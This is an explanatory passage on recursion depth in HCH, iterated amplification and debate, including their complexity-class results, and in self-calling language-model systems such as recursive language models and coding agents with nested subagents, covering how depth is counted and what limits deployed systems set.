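# Recursion depth in HCH and in practical self-calling language-model systems

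## HCH, iterated amplification and how recursion depth is counted

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised process for answering questions. A person who receives a question may consult copies of themselves about parts of it, and each copy may consult further copies, without limit. Nobody can run HCH, since the tree of consultations may never end. Iterated amplification is a scheme for training AI models to reproduce the answers of such a tree without running it. In self-calling systems, a language model hands parts of its task to fresh runs of itself or of another model. These systems do run a tree, though usually a shallow one. A tree's recursion depth is its number of levels, which researchers count in different ways.

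### The definition and a small tree

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016, Paul Christiano (2018) starts with a person called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that studied how people split up tasks, uses 351 × 5019 as an example. Each worker is a person with 15 minutes who sees only the question, the sub-questions asked so far and their answers. The first worker might ask for 300 × 5019 and 51 × 5019. Splitting a question like this is called decomposition. The worker given 300 × 5019 multiplies directly and replies 1,505,700. The worker given 51 × 5019 splits it again, into 50 × 5019 and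 1 × 5019, gets back 250,950 and 5,019, and replies 255,969. The first worker adds the two replies and returns 1,761,669. Combining answers is called aggregation, and it happens twice here, once for each worker who asked for help.

The tree has five nodes. Each node is one worker's run on one question, or one model run in a self-calling system. The worker with the original question is the root. The three workers who consult nobody are leaves; one is directly under the root and the other two are one level further down. Each node that splits its question hands out two sub-questions, so the branching factor is 2.

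HCH also assumes that answers arrive instantly. Ought notes that if they took time, the whole tree would have to finish within the root's 15 minutes, so there would be little point in delegating questions.

Nothing in the definition makes the splitting stop. If Hugh always passes his question on unchanged, the copies form an infinite chain and none of them does any work. The commenter Vaniver pointed this out under Christiano's post and suggested that Hugh answer what he can and split only what is too complicated. Another commenter, cousin_it, worried about an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer, which would be consistent with the definition. Christiano agreed that when the splitting never ends, a class of solutions fits the definition, and that ruling out the bad ones would take work. A depth limit removes this particular difficulty, because the lowest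 copies must answer alone and every answer above them then follows from theirs.

### Weak and strong HCH

The basic form of HCH, "weak HCH", is a branching tree, though some readers have concluded that it doesn't branch because the phrase about a copy consulting a copy reads like a single chain. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Alex Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes weak HCH as an infinite tree of people in boxes. "Strong HCH" is also a tree, but information can move around it differently.

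In weak HCH, a parent asks a copy one question and gets one answer. The parent cannot return to that copy later, and two copies under the same parent can share information only if the parent passes it along. Strong HCH, which Christiano introduced in a post of that name, lets the conversation continue. In Ought's account, a parent that creates a helper gets a pointer to it, such as @1. When the parent sends a message to @1, it gets back a reply and a second pointer, @2, to the helper's state after that exchange. The parent can follow up with @2, or go back to @1 and ask something different. Messages may contain pointers, so one copy can also put another in touch with a third.

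Zhu describes the strong form of HCH slightly differently from Ought, as copies that communicate directly and can read and write a shared external memory. Any copy might change that memory, whereas Ought treats each state of a helper as a fixed record, so no message can disturb a computation elsewhere in the tree. In both accounts, information can travel by routes other than from parent to child and back.

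Zhu adds that most people use "HCH" for the weak form, whereas Christiano had come to use it for the strong one. Below, "HCH" means the weak form, which is more useful for comparison with working programs. For example, *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a design in which AI agents start further agents, and siblings have no shared memory or communication channel. Depth is also a better measure for the weak form, because a parent in strong HCH can return to one helper a thousand times, adding a great deal of work without adding a level.

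### What Christiano claimed for it

Christiano offered HCH as "our best way to precisely specify 'a human's enlightened judgment'", roughly what a person would conclude given as much thinking as they wanted. He immediately added that it had plenty of problems, and in the version on Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* page he called it "a pretty problematic model" with few competitors. His claim is about how to define enlightened judgment, and it does not by itself imply that any system one could build would be clever or safe.

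Christiano defined variants of HCH that could be built. Given a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Given a reinforcement learner A, an algorithm that learns by maximising a score, max-HCHᴬ is A's output when it maximises the evaluation of a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ. Neither variant can be more capable than the P or A inside it. Christiano did not know whether they would be as capable, but his intuition was that the reinforcement-learning version probably would be and the prediction version probably would not. He was equally unsure whether such a system would keep reflecting the person's judgement, because a more guarded person makes the system more faithful but less capable.

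In the comments, a reader asked Christiano what a finite tree might do with ten levels, ten queries per person and a day of thought each. Christiano guessed that it could do something like go from no calculus to general relativity. He said this would depend on the person and that the copies would need pointers to data too large to pass along in full, and he noted that most people were less optimistic than he was. The reader replied that a day is not even enough to become fluent in calculus. If the root counts as one of the ten levels, the tree would use 1,111,111,111 days of human thought, so a direct test is unlikely.

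### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the recursive idea into a training procedure. It involves an expert H, in principle a person, and a model X that learns from H. A round has two steps:

1. *Amplification.* H takes a question Q, puts a sub-question to X, reads the answer, puts the next one, and after k sub-questions writes an answer A. H together with these calls to X forms a composite system, Amplifyᴴ(X).
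2. *Distillation.* X trains on the resulting pairs (Q, A) until it can give A directly on seeing Q, with no sub-questions.

The improved X then serves as the helper in the next round. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate H's choices and produces the training pairs instead.

The link to depth is a short induction. Write T₀(Q) for the answer H gives alone, and let

T_d(Q) = H(Q; T_{d−1}(Q₁), …, T_{d−1}(Q_k)),

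which is H's answer after reading the answers of k trees one level shallower. Suppose X already answers like T_{d−1}. Amplification puts H on top of X, and H with T_{d−1} for a helper is, by definition, T_d. Distillation then yields an X that answers like T_d. Each round adds one level, at the top of the tree, and n rounds starting from a model that imitates H alone should give the answers of a tree of depth n. In the 2018 paper X starts out answering at random, so the first round only teaches it to copy H, and depth runs one behind the number of rounds.

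One of the paper's five toy tasks makes this concrete. The model sees a permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 64 and must work out where x ends up after k applications of σ. Suppose H halves the problem: to apply σ 64 times, ask where 32 applications take x, then where 32 more take the result. Running the full tree would need 127 runs, with six levels below the root. In training, X would learn one application in the first round, two in the second, four in the third, and 64 in the seventh, and H would never ask more than two sub-questions about anything. (H in these experiments was a hard-coded algorithm, and the steps ran continuously in parallel, so the rounds are a simplification.)

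The induction holds only if distillation works, which means X has to match the composite system on the original questions and on every sub-question it will be asked in a later round. Christiano and colleagues list this among the conditions for success. Where X does not match the composite, its mistakes enter the next round's training data. Their X also learns by predicting the composite's answers, which makes it closer to HCHᴾ than to max-HCHᴬ, and HCHᴾ was the variant Christiano had expected to fall short of its learner. They leave the reinforcement-learning version to future work.

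A distilled model need not contain a tree. Each iteration performs a single step of decomposition, and X may learn shortcuts that treat the question as a whole. "Depth 6" in the permutation example therefore describes the answers X learns to match. X makes no calls when it is used, whereas depth in a self-calling system refers to runs that actually take place.

### Counting depth

From here on, depth means the number of levels of model runs under the root. A root that makes no calls has depth 0, a root whose helpers make no calls has depth 1, and the multiplication tree has depth 2. Only nested calls add depth. If a program calls a model a hundred times in a row, giving each run the notes from the previous one, the depth is still 0 because no run has called another.

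The depth numbers in *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) can be used without conversion. A recursive language model, or RLM, is a scaffold, an ordinary program that runs a model's calls and tools. It stores the prompt as a variable and lets the model write code that calls models on pieces of it. At maximum depth 0, the model can write code but cannot call other models. At maximum depth 1, the default, it can call plain models, and at higher maximum depths it can call further RLMs.

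Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, train agents to delegate to new instances of themselves and also number the root 0. But two systems of equal depth can have helpers with very different abilities. A helper in a depth-1 RLM is a plain model that receives and returns text, while a helper in *Recursive Agent Optimization* is another code-writing agent. The agents in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* are likewise full copies of their parent, with the same tools and the same ability to start other agents.

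Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, need a correction. They picture the pending runs as a stack, where each call places a new context on top and each return removes it. Their depth D is the greatest height of the stack, and the root's own context counts towards it. A run with no calls has D = 1, so one must subtract 1. (Their introduction also uses "depth 1" loosely for recursion of constant depth, which cannot be the D = 1 of their definitions.)

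| | Root alone | Root and helpers | Helpers with helpers of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels below the root | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Yang and colleagues, D | 1 | 2 | 3 |

When Yang and colleagues extend their theory to agent systems in general, they count only nested runs of the scaffold, not plain queries to a model. By that rule, the default RLM does not recurse at all, because its root calls only plain models. Counting every model run seems better for studying what goes wrong between levels. Even a plain model call starts with a fresh context, so the caller must decide what text to pass down and what to do with the answer.

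A run can also stop well short of the depth the system permits. The RLM figures are permitted depths, so a "depth 3" score comes from runs that could go three levels down but may not have. Gandhi and colleagues report both the permitted depth and the depth reached. On a synthetic crafting game, they permitted 12 levels at evaluation, and agents went as deep as 10. On questions about very long game transcripts, they permitted 2, and nearly all successful runs stopped at 1. On a web research task with a limit of 4, the deepest level reached averaged 2.9 on questions that a single agent could also solve and 4 on those that only the recursive agent solved. Since the latter runs reached the limit, they might have gone deeper with a higher one.

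## What deep recursion adds in theory

A language model can read only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. It can still contribute to a much longer computation if something else holds the rest of the work, and in a recursive system the paused callers do this. Yang and colleagues proved which problems a system can solve with contexts of a given length when it makes no calls, when it has a few levels of calls, and when depth is unlimited. They found that a few levels add no more than regular summarising would, while unlimited depth adds a great deal, though the construction needs an impractically large number of calls.

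### A stack of contexts

Yang and colleagues count depth using a stack of contexts. Only the top context is active, and the callers below it are paused. When a helper returns, its intermediate work disappears, and the caller continues with only the answer added to its text.

Local space is the length of the longest context in the stack, and global space is the total length of all the contexts. If a root and three nested helpers hold 1,000 tokens each, the local space is 1,000 and the global space is 4,000. Only the active context has to fit in the model's context window, and the others can stay on disk. Yang and colleagues therefore fix the local space at some size S and ask what greater depth makes possible.

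Their answers use classes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the length n of the input. P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, where the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n². Sorting a list is in P. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. EXPTIME, or EXP for short, contains the problems solvable in at most 2^p(n) steps, where p(n) is some polynomial in n. Go, generalized to boards of any size, is among the hardest problems in EXP.

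Everything in P is in PSPACE, because a machine cannot fill more memory cells than the number of steps it takes. Everything in PSPACE is in EXPTIME, because S memory cells have at most 2^O(S) arrangements, and a machine that returns to an earlier arrangement is in a loop. (O(S) means at most some constant times S.) P is provably smaller than EXPTIME, and complexity theorists widely believe that PSPACE is also smaller than EXPTIME.

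### What each depth can solve

TIME(f) and SPACE(f) stand for the problems that a machine can solve in about f steps or with about f memory cells.

| | With local space S | With contexts of polynomial length |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 0, no summarising | At least TIME(S), at most about TIME(S²) | P |
| Depth 0, with summarising | SPACE(S) | PSPACE |
| Any constant depth from 1 up | SPACE(S) | PSPACE |
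| Unlimited depth | TIME(2^O(S)) | EXPTIME |

A single run that keeps all its text fills its context after S tokens and has to stop. Summarising the text frees space, so the run can continue as long as its notes fit.

The constant-depth result needs only one level of helpers. A helper simulates a computation step by step until its context is nearly full. It then condenses the computation's current state and returns it as a new question, which the root forwards to a fresh helper. The root keeps no record of the exchange, so its context never grows. The helpers work one after another, each starting from the previous helper's summary, so this does no better than a single run that summarises as it goes.

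Yang and colleagues conclude that depth is the key resource and that shallow systems lack it. This is right about the complexity classes, but SPACE(S) is already a very high limit. It includes every computation whose working notes fit in the context, even one that runs for exponentially many steps. When a shallow system fails at a coding or research task, the task is probably well within that limit and the failure has some other cause.

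### Why unlimited depth goes further

In one simple game, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. To decide whether the player to move can win from a pile of four, a node asks one helper about a pile of three and another about a pile of two. If either helper returns "no", the player can leave the opponent in a losing position, so the node returns "yes". A node with an empty pile returns "no", because the opponent has just taken the last stone. For piles of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the answers are no, yes, yes, no and yes.

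No node here holds more than a pile size and two answers. The tree for four stones is four levels deep, and the tree for a million stones is a million levels deep, although "1,000,000" takes only seven digits to write. Each further digit makes the question one character longer and the tree ten times deeper. (This game has a shortcut, since the player to move loses exactly when the pile is a multiple of three. Many problems have no such shortcut.)

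Yang and colleagues give two proofs for unlimited depth, and one of them extends this to every problem in TIME(2^O(S)). It uses a classical theorem by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer to turn any such problem into a game whose positions take O(S) symbols to write down. A node receives a position, works out the two positions that can follow, and asks a helper about each. It combines the two answers with an OR if one good continuation is enough at that position, or with an AND if both have to be good. A chain of calls can pass through exponentially many positions while each context holds just one position and two bits.

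The other proof simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, whose head reads and writes one cell of a long tape at a time. After 2^S steps the tape may be much too long to fit in any context, but a node can still ask which symbol is in cell p after step t. To answer, it asks where the head was after step t − 1. If the head was elsewhere, the cell has not changed, so the node asks which symbol was in cell p after step t − 1. If the head was at p, the node asks for the machine's state and the symbol it read, then looks up what the machine writes. The recursion ends at step 0, when the tape contains the input, which every node can see.

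Such a question contains two numbers of O(S) binary digits, so it fits in a context. The system never stores the whole tape, because nodes recompute each cell when they need it. A constant-depth system has to carry the tape in its summaries, so the tape must fit in a context.

### Richer scaffolds

Yang and colleagues extend their theory from models that only call and return to working scaffolds that also run loops, use tools and query several models. In one example, a prover proposes proofs, and a verifier returns unfinished parts to the prover as new goals. These features don't raise the limits for either constant or unlimited depth. If no run stores more than L symbols, constant depth still gives at most SPACE(L) and unlimited depth at most TIME(2^O(L)), provided that the tools stay within similar limits.

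The argument for unlimited depth is that there are only 2^O(L) questions of length L or less. A computer could list them all in a table and fill in the answers over many passes, each time using the answers already there, until nothing changes. The table then contains every answer in the tree of calls, however deep the tree is. At constant depth, a computer can walk through the tree one branch at a time, remembering only the few contexts on the current branch.

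L includes any workspace a run has outside the model's context window. An agent that keeps files, or an RLM that keeps long variables, may have an L far larger than its window, which raises the limit on what even a shallow system can compute. In theory, depth matters most for systems whose only large memory is the stack.

### What the construction costs and assumes

Reaching TIME(2^O(S)) may take exponential depth, and the number of calls can be far larger. In the stone game, a tree that tries every move from four stones has 12 runs but only five different questions. From 20 stones, it has 28,656 runs and 21 different questions. Yang and colleagues' bound on the number of calls needed to simulate a Turing machine for T steps grows like 4^T, and T is exponential in S. Storing every answer outside the tree, so that each is computed only once, reduces the running time to 2^O(S). Their basic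 model has no such store, and a store for exponentially many answers would be exponentially large.

The theorems also require S to be at least n, so each context has room for the whole input. Recursion does not shorten the text that a node must read. If the answer is one sentence in a very long document, the difficulty is finding it, and more levels help only once a node has that sentence or some other way to fetch it. An RLM can fetch it by using code to search the stored prompt, so its results on long inputs are weak evidence about these theorems.

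Finally, the proofs assume that every node answers correctly. They also use a transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models) with hand-set weights and an idealised form of attention, and they do not show whether training would find such weights.

### Debate, amplification and HCH

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) had already used the same classes in AI alignment. In *AI safety via debate*, they proposed that two models argue about a question in front of a human judge. For the theory, they replaced the judge with an arbitrary error-free polynomial-time algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. With best play on both sides, a debate of polynomial length can then settle any question in PSPACE. They treated amplification as recursion of polynomial depth, which also corresponds to PSPACE.

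Their example of counting the primes below 2^n shows how similar amplification and debate are. In an amplification tree, the root splits the range in half, gets a count of the primes in each half, and adds the two counts. After n halvings, each leaf has a single number to test. The tree has 2^n leaves but only n levels. In a debate, Alice states the total and the count for each half. If she is lying about the total, at least one of the other counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. They repeat this with the half Bob chose until a single number is left, which the judge can check. The debate visits only one branch of the tree and relies on Bob to choose one that contains an error.

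Debate can do more than amplification with a few levels, because an opponent picks which branch to examine. Suppose the judge can only compare two holiday destinations at a time. Finding the best of 1,000 by amplification takes ten levels of pairwise comparisons. A debate takes two statements, because Alice names a place and Bob wins if he can name a better one. According to Irving's slides *Safety at OpenAI* (2019), each extra step moves debate up a hierarchy of complexity classes between P and PSPACE, whereas amplification with any fixed number of steps stays in P. Amplification stays in P because a tree of fixed depth has only polynomially many nodes if each node asks polynomially many questions, so the total work is polynomial.

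In Yang and colleagues' model, by contrast, constant depth already reaches PSPACE, because the model limits the length of a node's context but not its working time. The root can therefore forward exponentially many summaries to exponentially many helpers. A person in HCH has limited time and can ask only a limited number of questions, so going from a few levels to many matters more in HCH.

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger applied the method to a longer list of proposals. He assumed that the human H can solve any problem in P and can consult the model M during training, and that training produces an M that answers every question exactly as H would with M's help. He first showed that weak HCH reaches PSPACE. In his proof, H receives the complete state of a Turing machine, including its tape, carries out one step, and passes the new state to M. The tape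 has to fit in the question, so it can only be polynomially long.

A commenter then sketched a proof that questions about one cell at one time step would reach EXP. Hubinger had been preparing a similar proof, which he published as *Weak HCH accesses EXP* with help from Sam Eisenstat. Each question in his version specifies a time step and a distance from the machine's head. To find the symbol under the head at step i, H asks for the machine's state at step i − 1 and the symbols under the head and on either side of it at that step. Yang and colleagues used the same recursion six years later, but did not measure positions from the head.

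Hubinger's PSPACE strategy, like his EXP strategy, goes down one level for each step of the machine. A machine with polynomial memory can run for exponentially many steps, so depth alone does not separate the two results. But the PSPACE strategy does not need to be so deep. H could halve the number of steps at each level, as in the permutation task, and 2^k steps would take only k levels. This works because the halfway state is short enough to pass along. In the EXP case, the halfway state includes an exponentially long tape, so H cannot use halving and has to go back one step at a time.

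No strategy can reach all of EXP with polynomial depth unless PSPACE and EXP are equal. A computer could evaluate any tree of polynomial depth one branch at a time, storing polynomially many contexts of polynomial length, so the problem would be in PSPACE. Reaching EXP therefore requires both exponential depth and questions that refer to a small piece of a huge computation.

The difference would matter in training because each round of iterated amplification adds one level. The halving strategy therefore needs polynomially many rounds, and the EXP strategy, taken literally, needs exponentially many. Hubinger avoids this issue by starting from an M that is already optimal.

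Strong HCH goes beyond both classes. With pointers, H can work on a tape of any length by following references to the cells around the head. Hubinger showed that this lets strong HCH solve every problem in R, the class of problems that an algorithm can decide.

| What limits each node | Depth | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial time | Fixed | P |
| Polynomial time | Polynomial | PSPACE |
| Polynomial time | Exponential | EXP |
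| Polynomial time, with pointers | Unlimited | R |
| Polynomial context, no time limit | Constant, at least 1 | PSPACE |
| Polynomial context, no time limit | Unlimited | EXP |

Hubinger proved only lower bounds. Yang and colleagues' table-filling argument gives the matching upper bound of EXP for weak HCH, at least when every branch of the tree ends.

A commenter on Hubinger's first post questioned how far these results apply to real systems. The commenter argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P in practice, so nobody can build the optimal M that the proofs describe. The usual safety arguments for these schemes are also about an optimal M, so by the same reasoning they would not establish that anything built this way is safe. Hubinger agreed that such arguments need not apply to real models, but he did not think this was necessarily bad for the schemes. He took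 it as a reason to look for guarantees that hold when M is not optimal.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later narrowed the gap for debate. The 2018 proof assumes the honest debater can simulate exponentially many steps. In the 2023 protocols, the honest debater can win by simulating polynomially many steps, even against an opponent that simulates exponentially many.

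Another objection in the comments was that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, while people have fixed limits. A person can solve a tiny instance of a problem that is hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P. The same commenter found the debate proof more convincing than the Turing machine proofs, because a real debate would also narrow down a disagreement, while nobody expects HCH to work by tracking cells on a tape. This seems right, and it also applies to the theorem about unlimited depth. A working system splits a task into meaningful parts, such as chapters or modules, and the theorem can't be used to estimate how many levels that should take.

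### Two trained tests

Yang and colleagues also trained models to recurse. One test used satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false meets a list of conditions. They presented it as puzzles, such as which scientists join a project. A node checks for contradictions. If it finds none and the puzzle is still open, it picks a person, assumes that they join, and calls a helper with that assumption. If the helper returns "no", the node tries the opposite assumption. The prompts also give every helper the original puzzle.

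Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, was fine-tuned on such searches for easy puzzles (4 to 19 conditions) and medium ones (20 to 30), with at most 15 variables. It then scored 98% on 100 new easy puzzles and 95% on 100 new medium ones. On hard puzzles (31 to 50 conditions), which were not in its training data, it scored 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best scores among the larger models tested, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, were 88.0% on easy puzzles, 64.8% on medium ones and 52.9% on hard ones.

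Those larger models received only a prompt, whereas the recursive model had trained on worked searches for this task, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of recursion from that of training. With 100 puzzles, the 64% is also uncertain by about nine points either way. SAT is in PSPACE, since a search needs to remember only the current assumptions, so a single run that summarises could solve it in principle.

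The other test is better controlled. An exact solver determined whether the player to move can force a win in 4×4 Go positions, and recorded its searches. Yang and colleagues then trained three copies of a very small transformer, with 3.18 million parameters, on the same searches, each in a different format. The flat format is one long transcript. PENCIL, an earlier method, also uses a single context but erases each finished part of the search and keeps its result. In the recursive format, every position has its own context.

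| | Flat | PENCIL | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole search correct, usual lengths | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Whole search correct, longer searches than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Final answer correct, usual lengths | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Final answer correct and search valid, usual lengths | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Longest context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

For the longer searches, the researchers trained on the shortest examples and tested on the longest. The average recursive search grew from about 35 contexts to 316, but individual contexts still looked much like those in training. PENCIL erases only what is finished, so its context still contains every unfinished level above the current position. In the theory's terms, the PENCIL model has to read the global space, while the recursive model has to read only the local space. This probably explains much of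 the gap, and it is evidence that hiding the unfinished levels makes a long search easier to learn.

The test that produced the 38.5% was lenient in one respect, because the model predicted each token after seeing the correct text up to that point, so an early mistake could not mislead it later. The researchers let the models run on their own output only for searches of the usual lengths. They also never limited the recursive model to one or two levels, so neither test measures how much each additional level helps.

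## How deep working systems recurse

The working systems described here allow one to five levels of helpers by default. Even one level can do a lot of work, because a program can start hundreds of helpers in a single loop. The RLM is an example.

### The RLM algorithm

From the outside, an RLM looks like an ordinary model that receives text and returns text. Inside, the scaffold opens a Python session that lasts for the whole run. In the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, a run goes like this:

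1. The scaffold stores the prompt in the session as a variable and adds a function that calls a model.
2. It tells the root how long the prompt is, shows it a short excerpt from the beginning and explains how to reach the rest. The root never receives the whole prompt.
3. The root writes code. The code can search the prompt, cut it into pieces, call a helper on each piece inside a loop and keep the replies in new variables.
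4. The scaffold runs the code. It adds the code to the root's history, along with a shortened version of anything the code printed.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the root puts its final answer in a variable, which the scaffold returns.

The instructions for the root include a worked example about how many jobs the author of *The Great Gatsby* had. In the example, the root splits about a million characters of text into ten chunks and asks one helper the question for each chunk. It then passes the ten answers to an eleventh helper, which combines them. This tree has twelve nodes but a depth of 1, because the root makes all eleven calls itself.

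The root's context grows slowly because each turn adds only some code and a short extract. If a turn adds 2,000 tokens, GPT-5's context window of 272,000 tokens can hold 136 turns, and every turn can start any number of helpers.

Many other agents hold the prompt in the root's own context. Zhang and colleagues tested one of these, a CodeAct agent (a model that alternates between reasoning and running code) with an added function for calling helpers. It has depth 1, like the default RLM, but it scored much lower, so depth alone is a poor guide to what a system can do. Both used GPT-5 as the root. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions, here asked about 1,000 documents, the CodeAct agent scored 0 because the documents didn't fit in its context, while the RLM scored 91.3%. On OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries in a text of 32,000 tokens, the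 CodeAct agent scored 28.4 out of 100 and the RLM 58.0, even though that text fits easily in the CodeAct agent's context.

The root also decides how to split the task, and it can choose badly. LongCoT-mini is a benchmark of long problems whose parts depend on each other. GPT-5.2 on its own solved 38.7% of them, compared with 50.6% as the root of a depth-1 RLM and 65.6% when the RLM also received hints about how to split the problems. On the mathematics questions, the RLM without hints did worse than the model alone (5.6% compared with 26.0%), while the RLM with hints did better (32.0%).

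### Why the default helpers cannot call anyone

The software enforces the limit by checking each run's depth. According to the documentation for the RLM client, any run that has reached the maximum depth becomes an ordinary model call. At the default maximum of 1, the root gets a Python session, but its helpers get only a piece of text and a question, so they can't run code or call other models.

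With a higher depth limit, the root can call two functions. `llm_query` makes a plain model call, while `rlm_query` starts a complete RLM with its own Python session, which can call helpers too. Once a run is at the limit, `rlm_query` falls back to a plain call. The instructions describe `rlm_query` as slower and more expensive, and recommend it for sub-tasks that need several steps or their own division into chunks. The root may therefore never call `rlm_query`, even when the limit allows it.

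The client's documentation lists support for greater depths as unfinished work. Version 0.1.3 of the RLM package, released in June 2026, has both functions, so anyone who installs it can run deeper trees.

A tree with a depth limit can still be large, because a single level can contain many calls. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder, one of their root models, would make thousands of calls for basic tasks unless its instructions warned against this. DSPy, a library for building programs around language models, has a version of the RLM that limits the number of calls instead. Its *RLM* documentation gives default limits of 20 turns and 50 model calls, and lists no setting for depth.

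### Claude Code and other deployed agents

Anthropic changed the nesting limit in Claude Code, its coding agent, three times in 2026. Until June, Claude Code's helpers, called subagents, could not start subagents of their own. Anthropic's *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026) announced that they now could, down to five levels. Anthropic stopped at five "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". According to the July version of Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, users could not change the limit.

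The five-level limit lasted about six weeks. On July 21, according to the newsletter Claude Marketplaces, Anthropic cut the default to one level, which turned nesting off. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) reports that users could restore deeper nesting with a new setting, and that the same release capped concurrent subagents at 20 by default. Three days later, Anthropic raised the default to three levels, still below June's five. The Operator's Brief, another newsletter, described this as a jump in how much work agents do before anyone looks at it, and advised people with deep agent trees to choose a limit deliberately.

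In late November, the current version of Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* still gave the default as three. Anthropic counts levels below the main conversation, so this is a depth of 3 in the sense used here.

During the week of the July releases, Anthropic (2026) also extended the user's spending cap to subagents, so that running subagents stop when the user reaches it. Anthropic removed a separate cap of 200 subagents per session but kept the limits on depth and on simultaneous runs. The limit on simultaneous runs probably made it easier to bring nesting back, since it restrains a runaway tree whatever its depth.

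A subagent normally starts with an empty context. It receives standing instructions, a set of tools and a message from its parent describing the task. One of the tools starts further subagents. Claude Code removes this tool at the lowest permitted level, so a subagent there has to do the work itself. Claude usually decides when to delegate and what to ask, though a user can also request a particular subagent by name.

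There are two exceptions to the simple pattern of question and answer. A "fork" is a subagent that starts with a copy of its parent's whole conversation, and it cannot create another fork. Claude can also resume a finished subagent, with its full history, by sending a message to its identifier. This is closer to strong HCH than to weak HCH. In the July version of the documentation, resuming a subagent did not change its depth, so a parent could not use this to get around the depth limit.

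OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, permits five levels by default, which is also the maximum its setting accepts. By default, each agent can have five active children and the whole system can run eight helpers at once. If every agent down to the fourth level had five children, the tree would contain 3,905 helpers, nearly all of them waiting to run.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also lets users control nesting. According to a guide by Kno2gether, the setting is called `agents.max_depth`.

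### Helpers that are full agents

Systems that let the model decide when to call helpers existed before the RLM. Zhang and colleagues mention two, THREAD and ReDel. Both split tasks through recursive calls, but neither can handle an input longer than the underlying model's context window.

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* starts from the RLM and makes the helpers more capable. Each one can read and write files, run commands, search the web and make a plan before it starts. The parent first inspects the document to gauge the amount of work. It requests helpers directly for up to five entries, and for more it writes a script that creates all the helpers and runs them in parallel. The script avoids the model provider's limit on how many tools an agent can use in one turn, so the number of helpers can grow with the task. One document in the tests had 1,772 entries and 536,000 tokens, and a script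 can assign a separate helper to every entry. Each helper writes its result to a file, and the parent's script combines the results once all the helpers finish.

A helper that meets a complicated entry can write its own script, and by default the tree can be three levels deep. OOLONG is a benchmark in which the answer depends on information from all over a long document. On 199 OOLONG questions, with documents of 1,000 to 4 million tokens, the system scored 81.4% with GPT-5 in every role (95% confidence interval 76.0% to 86.5%). Earlier results with GPT-5 were 71.8% for a Codex agent and 64.4% for an RLM.

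This is good evidence that giving many entries to capable helpers is useful, but weak evidence that deeper recursion improves results. The entries in these documents are independent, so a single level of helpers could process them all. The researchers did not test different depth limits or report how deep the runs went. They attribute the RLM's lower score partly to its inability to run code, but an RLM's root does run code, and only its plain helpers cannot.

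The accounts of how often the parent delegated also conflict. According to the main results, every run produced a script that started helpers. According to the discussion of failures, the parent sometimes answered directly, mostly on longer documents. If the second account is right, some runs had a depth of 0. Scores did fall with length, from 100% on documents of 1,000 tokens to 66.7% on those of 4 million, but there were only 14 to 16 questions at each length.

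The systems in the table mostly use general-purpose models whose instructions describe their helpers, whereas Gandhi and colleagues trained their agents to delegate.

| System | Permitted depth | What a helper may do | Who chooses the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLM, default | 1 | Read text and reply | The root, in code |
| RLM, higher limit | Up to 3 in tests | Run code and call helpers, until the limit | Each RLM, in code |
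| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 by default, adjustable | Use tools and start subagents, until the limit | Claude, unless the user asks for a particular subagent |
| OpenClaw | 5 by default, adjustable from 1 to 5 | Delegate further, until the limit | Each agent |
| *Recursive Agent Harnesses* | 3 by default, adjustable | Use the same tools as its parent and start helpers, until the limit | Each agent, in a script for larger jobs |

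### How much text a shallow tree covers

Designers can keep recursion shallow partly because one level of helpers can read millions of tokens. If 100 helpers read 100,000 tokens each, they cover 10 million tokens at depth 1. The largest inputs in the RLM benchmarks are the document collections in BrowseComp-Plus, which contain 6 to 11 million tokens. According to the RLM's instructions, a helper can take about 500,000 characters, or roughly 125,000 tokens of English, so 88 helpers would be enough for the largest collection.

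The root can also handle the replies. If each of 100 helpers returns 500 tokens, the root has 50,000 tokens to read, less than a fifth of GPT-5's context window. An RLM's root can instead leave the replies in variables and use code to count or sort them.

In general, a tree in which every node above the leaves has b helpers, and every leaf reads w tokens, covers

b^d × w

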